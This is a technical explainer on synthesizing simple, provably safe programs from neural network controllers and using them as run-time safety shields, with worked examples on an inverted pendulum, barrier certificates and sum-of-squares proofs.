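# Synthesizing Simple, Verified Programs as Safety Shields for Neural Policies

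## Neural controllers, unsafe states and the idea of a shield

A safety shield is a run-time component that sits between a controller and the machine it steers, and replaces the controller's action whenever it cannot show that the action keeps the machine safe. Shields matter most for neural network controllers, which can perform well in thousands of trials and still act badly in a state that no trial reached. One way to build a shield is to fit a short deterministic program to the network's behaviour, prove that the program never leads to an unsafe state, and let the program take over when the network's action would take the system outside the region the proof covers. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) developed this approach for physical systems with continuous states and actions in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*. Their method (VRL) combined parts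 that other researchers had developed separately, mostly for other purposes.

### An inverted pendulum

The running example for VRL is an inverted pendulum, a rod that pivots at its base and, like a Segway, falls over unless something keeps correcting it. The pendulum's state $s$ consists of its angle $\eta$ from upright and its angular velocity $\omega$. The controller's action $a$ is a push that can take any real value. A neural policy for the pendulum is a neural network that takes $\eta$ and $\omega$ and returns $a$.

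Mechanics gives the rate at which the state changes, written $f(s,a)$. A digital controller acts only at fixed instants, 0.01 seconds apart in the 2019 experiments, and holds its action constant in between. If $t$ is that time step, the next state is approximately

$$s' = s + f(s,a)\,t.$$

Zhu and colleagues start every run with the pendulum at an angle between −20° and 20° and with an angular velocity in the same numerical range. A state is unsafe if either value reaches 90 in either direction. At an angle of 90°, the pendulum is horizontal.

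A *transition system* consists of a set of start states, a set of unsafe states and a rule for the next state. Every proof in VRL is about this model of the environment, which may not match the environment exactly. Zhu and colleagues note that the formula above can be a poor approximation when the dynamics are strongly nonlinear, and they also replace the non-polynomial terms in the pendulum's equations with polynomial approximations.

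Reinforcement learning sets the network's weights. The controller acts in an environment, usually a simulated one, and receives a numerical reward after each action. The training algorithm adjusts the controller to increase its expected total reward.

Safety is a different kind of requirement. Write $S_0$ for the start states, $S_u$ for the unsafe ones and $s_k$ for the state after $k$ steps. The system is safe if

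$$\forall s_0 \in S_0,\ \forall k \ge 0:\quad s_k \notin S_u.$$

There is no average in this formula, and no last step.

### Why a good score does not settle the matter

Training and testing cover only finitely many runs of finite length. Zhu and colleagues tightened a pendulum's safety bound from 90° to 30°, then ran its neural network 1,000 times for 5,000 steps (50 simulated seconds) each. The pendulum entered the unsafe region 41 times. If those entries fell in 41 different runs, a tester who watched 50 randomly chosen runs would have about a one in eight chance of seeing no failure. The network was trained under the looser bound, so its failures are not surprising, but the same calculation applies to any fault this rare. Even 1,000 runs without a failure would not show whether the pendulum stays safe after 50 seconds.

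In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) trained a network on a toy version of the video game Pong, in which a paddle must keep a bouncing ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. They then copied the network's behaviour into a decision tree with 31 nodes, which played perfectly in tests. But when a constraint solver searched the whole continuous range of starting positions, it found one, with the ball near the edge of the screen, from which the paddle oscillates and may miss. The original network did not fail from that position, but Bastani and colleagues say they had no way of knowing whether it failed from others.

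A reward can also measure something other than the property that matters. In the same paper, a network learned to balance a pole on a moving cart and earned the maximum score, but the pole was not stable in the engineer's sense, because it did not settle towards the upright position. This happened because the reward depended only on whether the pole stayed above a certain height.

Most tools for proving a neural network safe examine one decision at a time, checking whether the network can choose a forbidden action in a small region of states. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) explains that this is not enough. A policy determines which states it will meet next, so small errors can add up and lead a controller into danger even if it passes the check at every step. Checks over many steps must include the environment, and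 they still require a lot of computation. Even single-step checks were hard in 2018, when Bastani and colleagues tested how far they could disturb a state in Atari Pong before the chosen action changed. For a network, the verifier Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and reached its one-hour limit on a fifth, while each answer for a decision tree took under three seconds.

That gap is the reason for using a program. A small, regular program is far easier to reason about than a neural network, but this helps only if a suitable program exists and can be found.

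### Finding a program: sketches and counterexamples

The search technique comes from program synthesis, the branch of computer science in which software writes programs. A *program sketch* is a program template with unknown numbers that a synthesizer fills in. *Program sketching* (Solar-Lezama, 2012) gives a one-line example that multiplies $x$ by an unknown integer and requires the result to equal $x + x$, so the synthesizer should fill in 2. For the pendulum, a natural sketch is "return $\theta_1\eta + \theta_2\omega$", in which a person has chosen a weighted sum as the form of the controller and left the synthesizer to find the weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$.

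*Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis*, or CEGIS, fills the holes by repeating two steps. A synthesizer proposes a program that works on a small set of inputs, then a verifier looks for an input on which the program fails and adds it to the set. Suppose the loop starts on the multiplication sketch with only the input 0. Any integer works for that input, so the synthesizer might propose 5. The verifier finds that 5 fails for $x = 1$ and adds 1 to the set. The synthesizer then proposes 2, the only integer that works for both inputs.

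The early version of this loop, described in *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (2006) by Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, completed an implementation of the AES cipher in about an hour. Solar-Lezama later reported an AES sketch in which the synthesizer recovered more than 1,024 integer constants after trying only 600 candidates. This speed depends on what Solar-Lezama calls an empirical hypothesis, that a few inputs usually cover all the corner cases. The hypothesis fails for some sketches, and the loop may then have to work through every possible input.

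Control problems break two further assumptions. The 2006 system handled only finite programs, which take bounded input and stop after a bounded number of operations, and the later guarantees likewise hold for inputs up to a fixed bound. A pendulum controller, however, reads real numbers and never stops. The loop also needs a verifier that returns a failing input, but a failed safety proof for a continuous system often returns nothing usable. VRL therefore uses a weaker definition of *counterexample*, which is a start state that the current proof does not cover. The program may still be safe from that state, but this has not yet been proved.

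### Copying a network: PIRL and VIPER

A sketch allows many programs, and the neural network can help the synthesizer choose among them. The neural policy is called an *oracle* when the synthesizer only queries it for actions, without looking at its weights. For example, the synthesizer can give the network the state of a pendulum that leans 10° to the right and is momentarily at rest, record the push it returns, and repeat this for other states. The oracle and the program can read different inputs. For Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues used an oracle that read screen images to train a decision tree that read seven numbers.

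Two groups published ways of doing this in 2018. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, or PIRL (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018), fitted programs to a network that drove a simulated racing car. Its sketch allowed a program to switch between PID controllers, which are standard feedback rules that react to an error, its running total and its rate of change. The resulting programs were readable, and the one for acceleration used only two of the 29 available sensors. The programs were slower than the network, lapping the easier track in about 61.6 seconds against 54.3, but they steered more smoothly and finished laps on unfamiliar tracks where the network crashed.

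Verma and colleagues proved only modest properties of these programs. One theorem limits how sharply the acceleration command can change while the engine-speed readings are steady. Another bounds the size of the commands, but they concede that the bounds are of little use in this simulator, which clips the commands anyway. Neither theorem guarantees that the car stays on the road. They proved the theorems after the search had ended, so a failed proof would not have changed the program.

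Bastani and colleagues got closer with their tree-extraction algorithm, VIPER. The properties they checked concerned the controller and its environment together, and a failed proof led to a repair, though people made it. In toy Pong, they studied the losing position and added one node to the tree so that it took a safer action there. With either this change or a slightly longer paddle, the solver proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses. For the cart and pole, the proof covered only the first ten time steps and used a linear approximation of the physics. In their conclusion, they list automatic repair as an open direction and suggest looking for an invariant set to avoid such approximations. VRL later did something close to both.

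*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) groups PIRL with the counterexample-guided approach, VRL, as ways to obtain program-like policies. Their outputs are similar in form, but VRL accepts a program only once it has a safety proof.

### What a proof for all time looks like

No tool can check infinitely many steps one by one, but an *inductive invariant* can prove that a program stays safe at every step. It is a set of states that contains all the start states, contains no unsafe state, and that a given program never leaves once inside. Suppose a counter starts at 0 and adds 2 at every step, and 7 is the unsafe value. The even numbers form an inductive invariant because 0 is even, 7 is not, and adding 2 to an even number gives an even number. These three checks prove that the counter never reaches 7, however long it runs.

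A usable invariant for the pendulum must leave out some states that are not yet unsafe. A pendulum at 89° that is swinging outwards is still inside the bound but will be outside it a moment later, perhaps whatever the controller does. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, make the same point with a car heading for a cliff. The car has to brake long before the edge, so the states to avoid include all those from which braking comes too late. VRL searches for an invariant using a barrier certificate, a function whose sign separates the states a run can reach from the unsafe ones.

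An invariant is defined under a given program, so an invariant for the fitted program shows only that this program's actions never lead out of the set. It does not prove the same for the network, however closely the two match, because a single different push at a bad moment may be enough to leave the set.

PIRL and VIPER replace the network with a program or tree, which loses whatever the network did better. VRL keeps both the network and the program, and uses a shield so that the program intervenes only when necessary.

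### Shields before 2019

*Follow the STARs* (2025) traces shielding back to run-time monitoring of programs and the formal supervision of feedback controllers. The idea of automatically synthesizing a shield from a specification goes back to *Shield Synthesis* (2015), by Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, which was aimed at hardware designs. Their example is a traffic-light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. The real controller may be too complicated to verify because it handles pedestrian buttons, sensors and traffic optimization. The shield only enforces a few rules: never show green to both roads, and show red to both when an emergency vehicle approaches. If the controller outputs two greens, the shield turns at least one of them red.

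A shield that always showed two reds would obey both rules but be useless. Bloem and colleagues therefore ask for minimum interference as well as correctness, so the shield should change an output only when it must, and then as little as possible. A related measure for later shields is *permissiveness*, which is how rarely a shield overrides actions that would have been safe.

Alshiekh and colleagues brought shields to reinforcement learning. Their shield can act before the learner, by giving it a list of safe actions, or after it, by correcting an unsafe choice. In both cases, the designers compute the shield by solving a game in which the system must never enter a state from which the environment can force it into an unsafe one. Solving that game requires a finite description of the environment. A pendulum has infinitely many states, so the designers must first group them into finitely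 many cells. Zhu and colleagues object that these cells tend to be either too coarse to be useful or too numerous to analyse, and that automated tools for producing them often took hours on systems with only four variables.

Shields for continuous systems existed before VRL. They relied on Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which, according to Zhu and colleagues, could not go much beyond five variables. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) still compute their shields from a finite model, and they describe building that model as the main remaining burden on the user. However, they also cite newer work that extends shields to infinite and continuous domains.

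### The method as a whole

VRL begins with a trained network, a transition system and a sketch of a program with unknown numbers. It queries the network as an oracle and adjusts these numbers until the program behaves much like the network while avoiding unsafe states. It then looks for an inductive invariant that proves the program safe. If the proof does not cover every start state, VRL picks an uncovered one, fits and proves another program for a region around it, and adds that program as another branch, repeating this until the branches together cover all the start states. The network then runs alongside the resulting program. At every time step, the shield uses the transition system to predict the state that the network's action would lead to. If that state lies inside the invariant, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, it substitutes the program's action, which counts as one *intervention*.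 Either way, the next state is inside the invariant, so the combined system stays safe as long as the model matches the machine, even without any proof about the network itself.

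## Fitting a simple program to the neural policy

VRL can only find programs that its language allows, and Zhu and colleagues keep that language small so that a proof stays within reach. They define it with a grammar, a set of rules for building large expressions out of smaller ones:

$$
\begin{aligned}
E &::= v \;\mid\; x \;\mid\; \oplus(E_1,\dots,E_k)\\
\varphi &::= E \le 0\\
P &::= \textbf{return } E \;\mid\; \textbf{if } \varphi \textbf{ then return } E \textbf{ else } P
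\end{aligned}
$$

A vertical bar means "or". An expression $E$ is a number $v$, a state variable $x$, or a combination of smaller expressions by an operator $\oplus$ such as addition or multiplication, so every expression is a polynomial. A condition $\varphi$ tests whether a polynomial is at most zero. A program $P$ either returns the value of a polynomial as its action or tests a condition, returning the value of a polynomial if the condition holds and running the rest of the program otherwise. The language has no loops and no memory, so the action depends only on the current state. Polynomials suit the later proof because efficient solvers exist for polynomial inequalities over the real numbers.

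The user writes a sketch for the returned expression only and leaves the branches to the counterexample loop. For all 15 systems in the 2019 experiments, Zhu and colleagues used the same linear sketch:

$$P_\theta(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \theta_1x_1 + \theta_2x_2 + \dots + \theta_nx_n + \theta_{n+1}.$$

The pendulum example drops the constant $\theta_{n+1}$, which leaves two numbers to find. By comparison, one of the pendulum networks had hidden layers of 240 and 200 neurons, or about 49,000 weights. For the pendulum with the 90° bound, the search returned

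$$P(\eta,\omega) = -12.05\,\eta - 5.87\,\omega.$$

Positive values of $\eta$ and $\omega$ mean that the pendulum leans to the right and is swinging further right. Both terms are then negative, and the program pushes left. At $\eta = 0.1$ and $\omega = 0.1$, in the program's units, the push is −1.79. If the pendulum leans just as far but is swinging back at the same speed ($\omega = -0.1$), the terms partly cancel and the push is only −0.62. Once its return speed exceeds about 2.05 times its angle, the push changes sign and brakes the pendulum. The program is a PID controller without the running total, and a control engineer might well have written it by hand.

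### The score that the search maximizes

Zhu and colleagues state the goal as finding, among all provably safe programs, the one closest to the oracle. The search itself uses something easier to compute, a score over simulated runs. For a run $h$ that passes through the states $s_0, \dots, s_T$, the score is

$$
d(\pi, P_\theta, h) = \sum_{t=0}^{T}
\begin{cases}
-\lVert P_\theta(s_t) - \pi(s_t)\rVert & \text{if } s_t \notin S_u,\\
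-\mathrm{MAX} & \text{if } s_t \in S_u.
\end{cases}
$$

Here $\pi(s_t)$ is the network's action in state $s_t$, and MAX is a large constant. In a safe state, the program loses points according to how far its action is from the network's. For the pendulum, Zhu and colleagues square this distance. In an unsafe state, the program loses MAX points regardless of its action. The search looks for the $\theta$ with the highest expected score over runs that $P_\theta$ itself produces.

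MAX has to be large relative to the ordinary disagreement between the program and the network. Suppose a run lasts 100 steps. Program A copies the network exactly but spends one step in the unsafe region, while program B stays safe but differs from the network by 0.5 at every step. With squared distances, A scores −MAX and B scores −25. B scores higher if MAX is 1,000, but A would score higher if MAX were 10.

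The penalty replaces the requirement of provable safety only during the search. A good score means that the sampled runs mostly avoided unsafe states for $T$ steps, which is the same kind of evidence that testing the network provides.

### Why the program generates its own runs

A program fitted only to a recording of the network at work could fail when it runs alone, though this method might seem simpler. A good network keeps the pendulum close to upright, so almost all the recorded states would have small angles. The program could match them well and still be badly wrong at 15°. When the program ran alone, a few small errors could carry the pendulum out to 15°, where the program's errors would be larger.

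This problem is well known in imitation learning, where a learner is trained to copy an expert's actions. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It first records the expert's actions and fits a learner to them. Then it runs the learner, labels each state the learner reaches with the action the expert would have taken, adds these examples to the dataset and fits a new learner to all the data. After several rounds, the dataset covers the states that the learner tends to reach.

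Two bounds show how much this helps. Let $T$ be the number of steps in a run, let each step carry a penalty between 0 and 1, and let $\epsilon$ be the learner's rate of wrong actions. If $\epsilon$ is measured on the states the expert visits, the learner's total penalty can exceed the expert's by as much as $T^2\epsilon$. If it is measured on the states the learner visits, the excess is at most $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total when the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With 1,000 steps and one error in 10,000, the first bound is 100 and the second is $0.1u$. If the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, $u$ is small. If mistakes are irrecoverable, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the second bound is also 100.

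These bounds count each action as right or wrong, which suits a game with a few buttons. With continuous actions, a linear program will be slightly wrong in almost every state, returning −1.79, for example, where the network returns −1.80. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that such errors can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even if the physical system is stable. Expert data that cover the state space well prevent this growth, even for unstable systems. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites evidence that changing the learning procedure alone cannot remove the exponential growth, and examines remedies that change how the data are collected.

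VRL queries the network in the states the program visits, which gives it some of this coverage. Unlike DAgger, it keeps no dataset. Each update uses fresh runs from slightly altered versions of the current program, so the score reflects how changing $\theta$ affects both the states visited and the actions taken in them. Zhu and colleagues do not prove an error bound like DAgger's for this search. They rely on the later safety proof, which does not depend on how closely the program imitates the network.

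### The random search, line by line

To improve the score, VRL uses random search, a method at least 50 years old. The procedure is short:

1. Set every unknown number in $\theta$ to 0.
2. Draw a random direction $\delta$, with one entry for each unknown, from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero.
3. Run the program with the numbers $\theta + \nu\delta$, where $\nu$ is a small positive constant, and collect a set of runs $C_1$.
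4. Run it with the numbers $\theta - \nu\delta$ and collect a set of runs $C_2$.
5. Score both sets against the network and update $\theta$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\left[\frac{d(\pi, P_{\theta+\nu\delta}, C_1) - d(\pi, P_{\theta-\nu\delta}, C_2)}{\nu}\right]\delta.$$

6. Repeat from step 2 until $\theta$ settles, then return the program.

If the runs in $C_1$ score higher, the bracket is positive and $\theta$ moves along $\delta$; otherwise, if those in $C_2$ score higher, it moves the opposite way. The step grows with the difference in scores. The method needs no derivatives, which is convenient because the score drops abruptly at the edge of the unsafe region.

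A system with one state variable is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the oracle is $\pi(s) = -3s$ and the sketch is $\theta s$, so the correct value of $\theta$ is −3. The visited states are fixed at 1 and −1, the distance is squared, and $\nu = 0.1$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\delta = 1$. At $\theta = 0$, the two trial programs are $0.1s$ and $-0.1s$. The program $0.1s$ differs from the oracle by 3.1 in each state, so its score is $-2 \times 3.1^2 = -19.22$. The program $-0.1s$ differs by 2.9 and scores −16.82. The difference between the scores is −2.4. Dividing by $\nu$ gives −24, and multiplying by $\alpha$ gives an update of −2.4, so the new $\theta$ is −2.4. The second row of the table repeats the calculation from this value.

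| Update | Old θ | Score at θ + 0.1 | Score at θ − 0.1 | Difference ÷ ν | New θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −19.22 | −16.82 | −24 | −2.4 |
| 2 | −2.4 | −0.98 | −0.50 | −4.8 | −2.88 |

The distance to −3 shrinks from 3 to 0.6 and then to 0.12. These steps are twice as long as $\alpha$ times the gradient. The score, $-2(\theta+3)^2$, has a slope of −12 at $\theta = 0$, but the update used −24. The two trial programs are $2\nu$ apart, so an estimate of the slope should divide by $2\nu$. Zhu and colleagues divide by $\nu$ and call the result an unbiased estimate of the gradient. The same formula and description appear in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018), which they build on. Halving $\alpha$ cancels the extra factor of 2, so the slip is harmless.

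The example is more stable than a real search because it uses $\delta = 1$ and a fixed set of states. With $\delta = 2$, the first update would overshoot to −9.6. Mania and colleagues reduce this kind of swing by averaging over several random directions before each update. In a real search, the states also vary, so one trial program may enter the unsafe region while the other just misses it, and their scores then differ by about MAX or more. Mania and colleagues met a similar problem with a simulated humanoid, which sometimes fell early and lost most of its reward. They divide each step by the standard deviation of the rewards. Without this division, the steps would have been a thousand times larger by the 300th update than at the start. The pseudocode for VRL includes neither the averaging nor the division.

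Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the search may not find the best program for a given sketch, but they report that it often finds good ones reasonably fast. On their seven simplest systems, querying the network took most of the time needed to build a shield.

### Is the network needed at all?

Reinforcement learning could also set a program's numbers directly, with no network to copy. Zhu and colleagues tried this on the pendulum, with the added restriction that the push stay strictly between −1 and 1, as it might in a low-power device. They trained a linear program with policy gradients (the standard way of adjusting a policy to increase its reward) and with random search. Both methods failed despite many attempts to tune the learning rates and rewards. They attribute the failures to overfitting. When they trained a network first and fitted a program to it, they quickly found a linear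 program that met the restriction.

The successful program is itself linear, so a suitable linear rule existed and the direct search failed to find one. The oracle may have helped because it supplies a target action in every state, while the reward for a whole run gives little information about which action was wrong. But this is one comparison on one system, and Zhu and colleagues do not report how many attempts they made or how often they succeeded.

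Results on other tasks suggest the opposite. Mania and colleagues trained linear controllers directly by random search on a standard set of simulated walking and swimming robots. Their method needed as little data as the best methods of the time, and its controllers earned an average reward of over 11,500 on the humanoid, the highest then reported. However, a version of the algorithm that did not rescale the state variables could not train the humanoid, and results still varied widely between random seeds. The rewards also measured movement, not safety. Zhu and colleagues object that a single linear controller of this kind could not guarantee safety on their own systems. This objection is weakened by their finding that a single linear program was enough on 11 of the 15 systems. It also has more to do with the controller's lack of branches than with training it without a neural oracle.

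Classical control theory also provides controllers that don't require a neural network. One is the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a linear rule calculated to keep the state near a target without excessive control effort. Zhu and colleagues found that LQR controllers could regularly break the safety constraints, because the calculation does not include which states are unsafe.

Zhu later helped to develop a way of training branching programs without an oracle. Qiu and Zhu (2022), in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning without Oracles*, replace each hard branch during training with a smooth blend. Instead of running either branch $C$ or branch $E$, the program returns

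$$\sigma(B)\,C + (1-\sigma(B))\,E,$$

where $B$ is the quantity that the condition tests and $\sigma$ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. Gradient methods can then adjust the conditions and the actions together. Qiu and Zhu treat the choice of program structure in a similar way, as a weighted mixture of all the structures up to a certain size, and keep the most likely one at the end. They agree that imitating an oracle is much easier than the full learning problem. Their complaint is that the imitating program often performs significantly worse than the network. Their own method maximizes reward, so it shows that a search can manage without an oracle but not that the result would pass a safety proof.

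### When the network is a bad example

Copying the network is an odd choice for VRL, which exists because the network may be unsafe. Shi, He and colleagues (2024) argue in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* that imitation can give a program the wrong feedback and lead it to adopt unsafe behaviour. Their method, Aegis, therefore refines its program mainly by reward.

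Racing experiments by Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, support this worry. They trained networks on five simulated tracks, with 25 random seeds each, then fitted programs to the networks with PIRL's algorithm and trees with VIPER. They also tested their own method, PROPEL, which updates the oracle. It adds a small neural correction to the current program, improves the sum by reinforcement learning, fits a new program to the improved controller and repeats. The table gives the share of seeds that ended in a crash.

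| Track | Network | PIRL and VIPER copies | PROPEL programs | PROPEL trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track | 24% | 24% | 4% | 4% |
| E-Road | 28% | 28% | 4% | 4% |
| Aalborg | 40% | 40% | 12% | 16% |
| Ruudskogen | 68% | 68% | 16% | 24% |
| Alpine-2 | 92% | 92% | 16% | 36% |

The copies crashed exactly as often as the networks on every track. PROPEL did much better, but it also had a better starting point. This was a simple hand-written controller that never crashed, though it took about four times as long as the network to lap G-Track. When Verma and colleagues started PROPEL from trained networks instead, it too failed on several tracks, even though it is designed to improve on the policy it starts from.

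VRL partly addresses this problem with the unsafe-state penalty. If copying the network leads into the unsafe region, the program's score drops by MAX for every step it spends there, so the search moves towards numbers that keep the system safe but make the program act differently from the network. On Oscillator, an 18-variable system whose network often crossed the safety boundary, this penalty outweighed closeness to the network. As a result, 26% of the shield's interventions did not prevent an unsafe action, making the shield somewhat more restrictive than necessary.

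The penalty applies only after a sampled run reaches an unsafe state. In the safe states just before it, the program still scores better by copying the network, including the action that leads to the failure. The network may also choose poor actions in states it rarely saw in training, and the program's own runs can easily reach those states. *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (Rajeswaran, Lowrey et al., 2017) found that simulated walkers trained from a narrow range of starting positions walked well but could not get up after a small push knocked them over. The problem came from the training conditions, which were also standard for neural networks, although the walkers' controllers were not neural networks. An oracle with this weakness would also fail DAgger's condition that the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes.

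### Safe without matching the network

A program defined by two numbers cannot reproduce everything a network with 49,000 weights does, but Zhu and colleagues argue that it only has to keep the system safe. They give the example of a robot that can stand up with a linear controller but cannot learn to walk efficiently with one. If safety means not falling, the linear controller could serve as a shield for a neural network that makes the robot walk.

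In the example, Rajeswaran and colleagues changed a standard walking task so that some runs began with the simulated robot lying on the ground. The linear controller learned to get up and move forward, though with a less efficient gait than a neural network. On the standard task, where the robot starts upright, it scored 5,234 and a network scored 5,594. Linear controllers can therefore do more than the analogy suggests. But the experiment measured rewards and did not prove anything about safety, so it makes the idea plausible without establishing it.

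The 2019 results are better evidence. Zhu and colleagues measured how many steps each system took on average to settle into a steady state under the shielded network and under the program alone. The program was slower on all 15 systems, though each system's program had a safety proof. On the pendulum, the program took 58.6 steps and the shielded network took 44.2. On a cart that balances a pole, the program took 1,912.6 steps and the shielded network took 681.3.

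A single linear program may not be enough to meet a tight safety requirement. When Zhu and colleagues reduced the pendulum's permitted angle to 23°, only 3° beyond the largest starting angle, they concluded that a single safe linear program was difficult, if not impossible, to find. For this case, VRL produced a program with three branches, each with its own pair of weights.

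## Proving the program safe with a barrier certificate

To prove a branch of the fitted program safe, VRL searches for a barrier certificate, a function $E$ that assigns a number to every state. Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004) developed the technique in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* for systems that combine continuous motion with sudden switches between modes. Their version treats time as continuous, while VRL uses discrete time steps.

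### Three conditions that imply safety

Let $s'$ be the state that follows $s$ when the program chooses the action. Zhu and colleagues require that:

1. $E(s) > 0$ for every unsafe state $s$;
2. $E(s) \le 0$ for every start state $s$;
3. $E(s') \le E(s)$ for every state $s$.

These conditions imply that the program is safe. Let $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ be any run of the program. By condition 2, $E(s_0) \le 0$. By condition 3, each value of $E$ along the run is at most the one before it, so $E(s_k) \le 0$ for every $k$. By condition 1, $E$ is positive on every unsafe state, so no $s_k$ is unsafe. The states with $E(s) \le 0$ therefore form an inductive invariant, which proves safety without calculating any runs.

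A system with one state variable shows the conditions at work. Let the next state be

$$s' = s + 0.1(s + a),$$

with start states $|s| \le 1$ and unsafe states $|s| \ge 2$. Without any control ($a = 0$), the state grows by 10% per step and eventually becomes unsafe unless it starts at exactly 0.

Suppose the program is $a = -3s$, which gives $s' = 0.8s$, and try $E(s) = s^2 - 1$. $E$ is at least 3 on unsafe states and at most 0 on start states. Over one step it changes by $0.64s^2 - s^2 = -0.36s^2$, which is never positive. All three conditions hold, so the program is safe.

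The weaker program $a = -0.5s$ gives $s' = 1.05s$. The same $E$ now rises by $0.1025s^2$ per step, so condition 3 fails everywhere except at 0. No other $E$ would help, because the program is unsafe. A run that starts at 1 reaches about 2.08 after 15 steps.

A safe program usually has many certificates. For $a = -3s$, the function $E(s) = s^2 - 3.9$ also works. It is at least 0.1 on unsafe states and at most −2.9 on start states, and it changes by the same $-0.36s^2$ per step. But its invariant is $|s| \le 1.97$, almost twice as wide as $|s| \le 1$. When the program is used as a shield, the invariant determines which of the network's actions are overridden. If the state is 1 and the network chooses $a = 0$, the next state is 1.1. A shield with the wider invariant would allow this harmless action, which a shield with the narrower one would override.

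### Filling in a polynomial template

VRL finds $E$ much as it finds a program, by filling in the unknown numbers in a template. The user chooses a maximum degree, and the template contains every product of state variables up to that degree, each with an unknown coefficient:

$$E_c(s) = \sum_i c_i\, b_i(s).$$

For the pendulum at degree 4, the products $b_i$ run from $\eta^4$ and $\eta^3\omega$ down to the constant 1.

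The scalar system with $a = -3s$ is small enough to solve by hand. At degree 2, the template is $E(s) = c_0 + c_1s + c_2s^2$, and the drop in one step is

$$E(s) - E(s') = 0.2\,c_1 s + 0.36\,c_2 s^2.$$

Condition 3 requires this to be non-negative for every $s$. Near $s = 0$ the first term dominates, and it changes sign with $s$, so $c_1$ must be 0. Then $c_2$ cannot be negative. The other two conditions become $c_0 + c_2 \le 0$ and $c_0 + 4c_2 > 0$, which together rule out $c_2 = 0$. Every quadratic certificate is therefore a positive multiple of $s^2 - c$, with $1 \le c < 4$.

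Each requirement here is linear in the unknown coefficients because VRL has already fixed the program, which makes $s'$ a known function of $s$. Any weighted average of two functions that meet the three conditions therefore meets them too, so the valid certificates form a convex set, and efficient solvers exist for convex problems. Zhu and colleagues' argument proves only that this set is convex. They also describe $E$ as convex, but a single $E$ may have several local minima.

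Searching for the program and the certificate together would lose this advantage, because $E(s')$ would then contain products of unknowns. *Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization* (Fochesato, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recovers a convex problem for linear systems by using a linear controller and a quadratic certificate. It also has the solver maximize the invariant's volume. The three conditions alone don't favor a larger invariant, so a solver may return $s^2 - 1$ as readily as $s^2 - 3.9$.

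### Sums of squares

With one variable, it is easy to see whether a polynomial ever becomes negative. With many variables, the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Prajna and Jadbabaie use a stricter test that a computer can carry out. If a polynomial equals a sum of squares of other polynomials, it cannot be negative anywhere. For example, the minus sign in $x^4 - x^2 + 1$ might suggest trouble, but

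$$x^4 - x^2 + 1 = (x^2 - 1)^2 + x^2.$$

To find such a rewriting, a solver arranges the polynomial around a symmetric matrix, known as a Gram matrix:

$$x^4 - x^2 + 1 =
\begin{pmatrix} 1 & x & x^2 \end{pmatrix}
\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & -1\\ 0 & 1 & 0\\ -1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}
\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ x \\ x^2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

More than one matrix gives the same polynomial, because an $x^2$ term can come from $x \cdot x$ or from $1 \cdot x^2$. A matrix with −1 in the centre and 0 in the two corners that now hold −1 would also give this polynomial, but it would not prove that the polynomial is never negative. The matrix above does, because it is *positive semidefinite*, which means that the product cannot be negative whatever three numbers replace $1$, $x$ and $x^2$. A polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when it has a positive semidefinite Gram matrix. Searching for one is a semidefinite program,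 a standard type of convex problem, which VRL solves with the commercial solver Mosek.

Conditions 1 and 2 apply only to part of the state space, so the solver needs a way to ignore the rest. Suppose a region consists of the states where $g(s) \ge 0$. To prove that $E$ is at least some small $\varepsilon > 0$ there, the solver looks for a sum of squares $\sigma$ such that

$$E(s) - \varepsilon - \sigma(s)\,g(s)$$

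is also a sum of squares. Inside the region, $\sigma g$ is non-negative, so $E \ge \varepsilon$. Outside it, $\sigma g$ can be negative and $E$ may take any sign.

For the scalar program and $E = s^2 - 3.9$, the whole proof comes down to three identities:

$$
\begin{aligned}
E(s) &= 0.1 + 1\cdot(s^2 - 4),\\
-E(s) &= 2.9 + 1\cdot(1 - s^2),\\
E(s) - E(s') &= (0.6s)^2.
\end{aligned}
$$

The first identity covers the unsafe states, where $s^2 - 4 \ge 0$, and the second covers the start states, where $1 - s^2 \ge 0$. The multiplier $\sigma$ is 1 in both. Finding such identities can take a long computation, but checking them requires only school algebra.

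A solver works with rounded numbers, so the identities in its answer usually hold only approximately. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, stress that a certificate from a numerical method needs a separate formal check before it guarantees safety. Another remedy, from *Exact safety verification of hybrid systems using sums-of-squares representation*, is to refine the numerical answer into a certificate with rational coefficients that meets the conditions exactly.

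### Why a failed search proves little

If the solver finds no certificate, the program could still be safe. Even if the solver has ruled out every certificate of the chosen form, one of higher degree may exist. For one pendulum network, VRL found no certificate of degree 2 in two hours but found one of degree 4 in 22.6 seconds.

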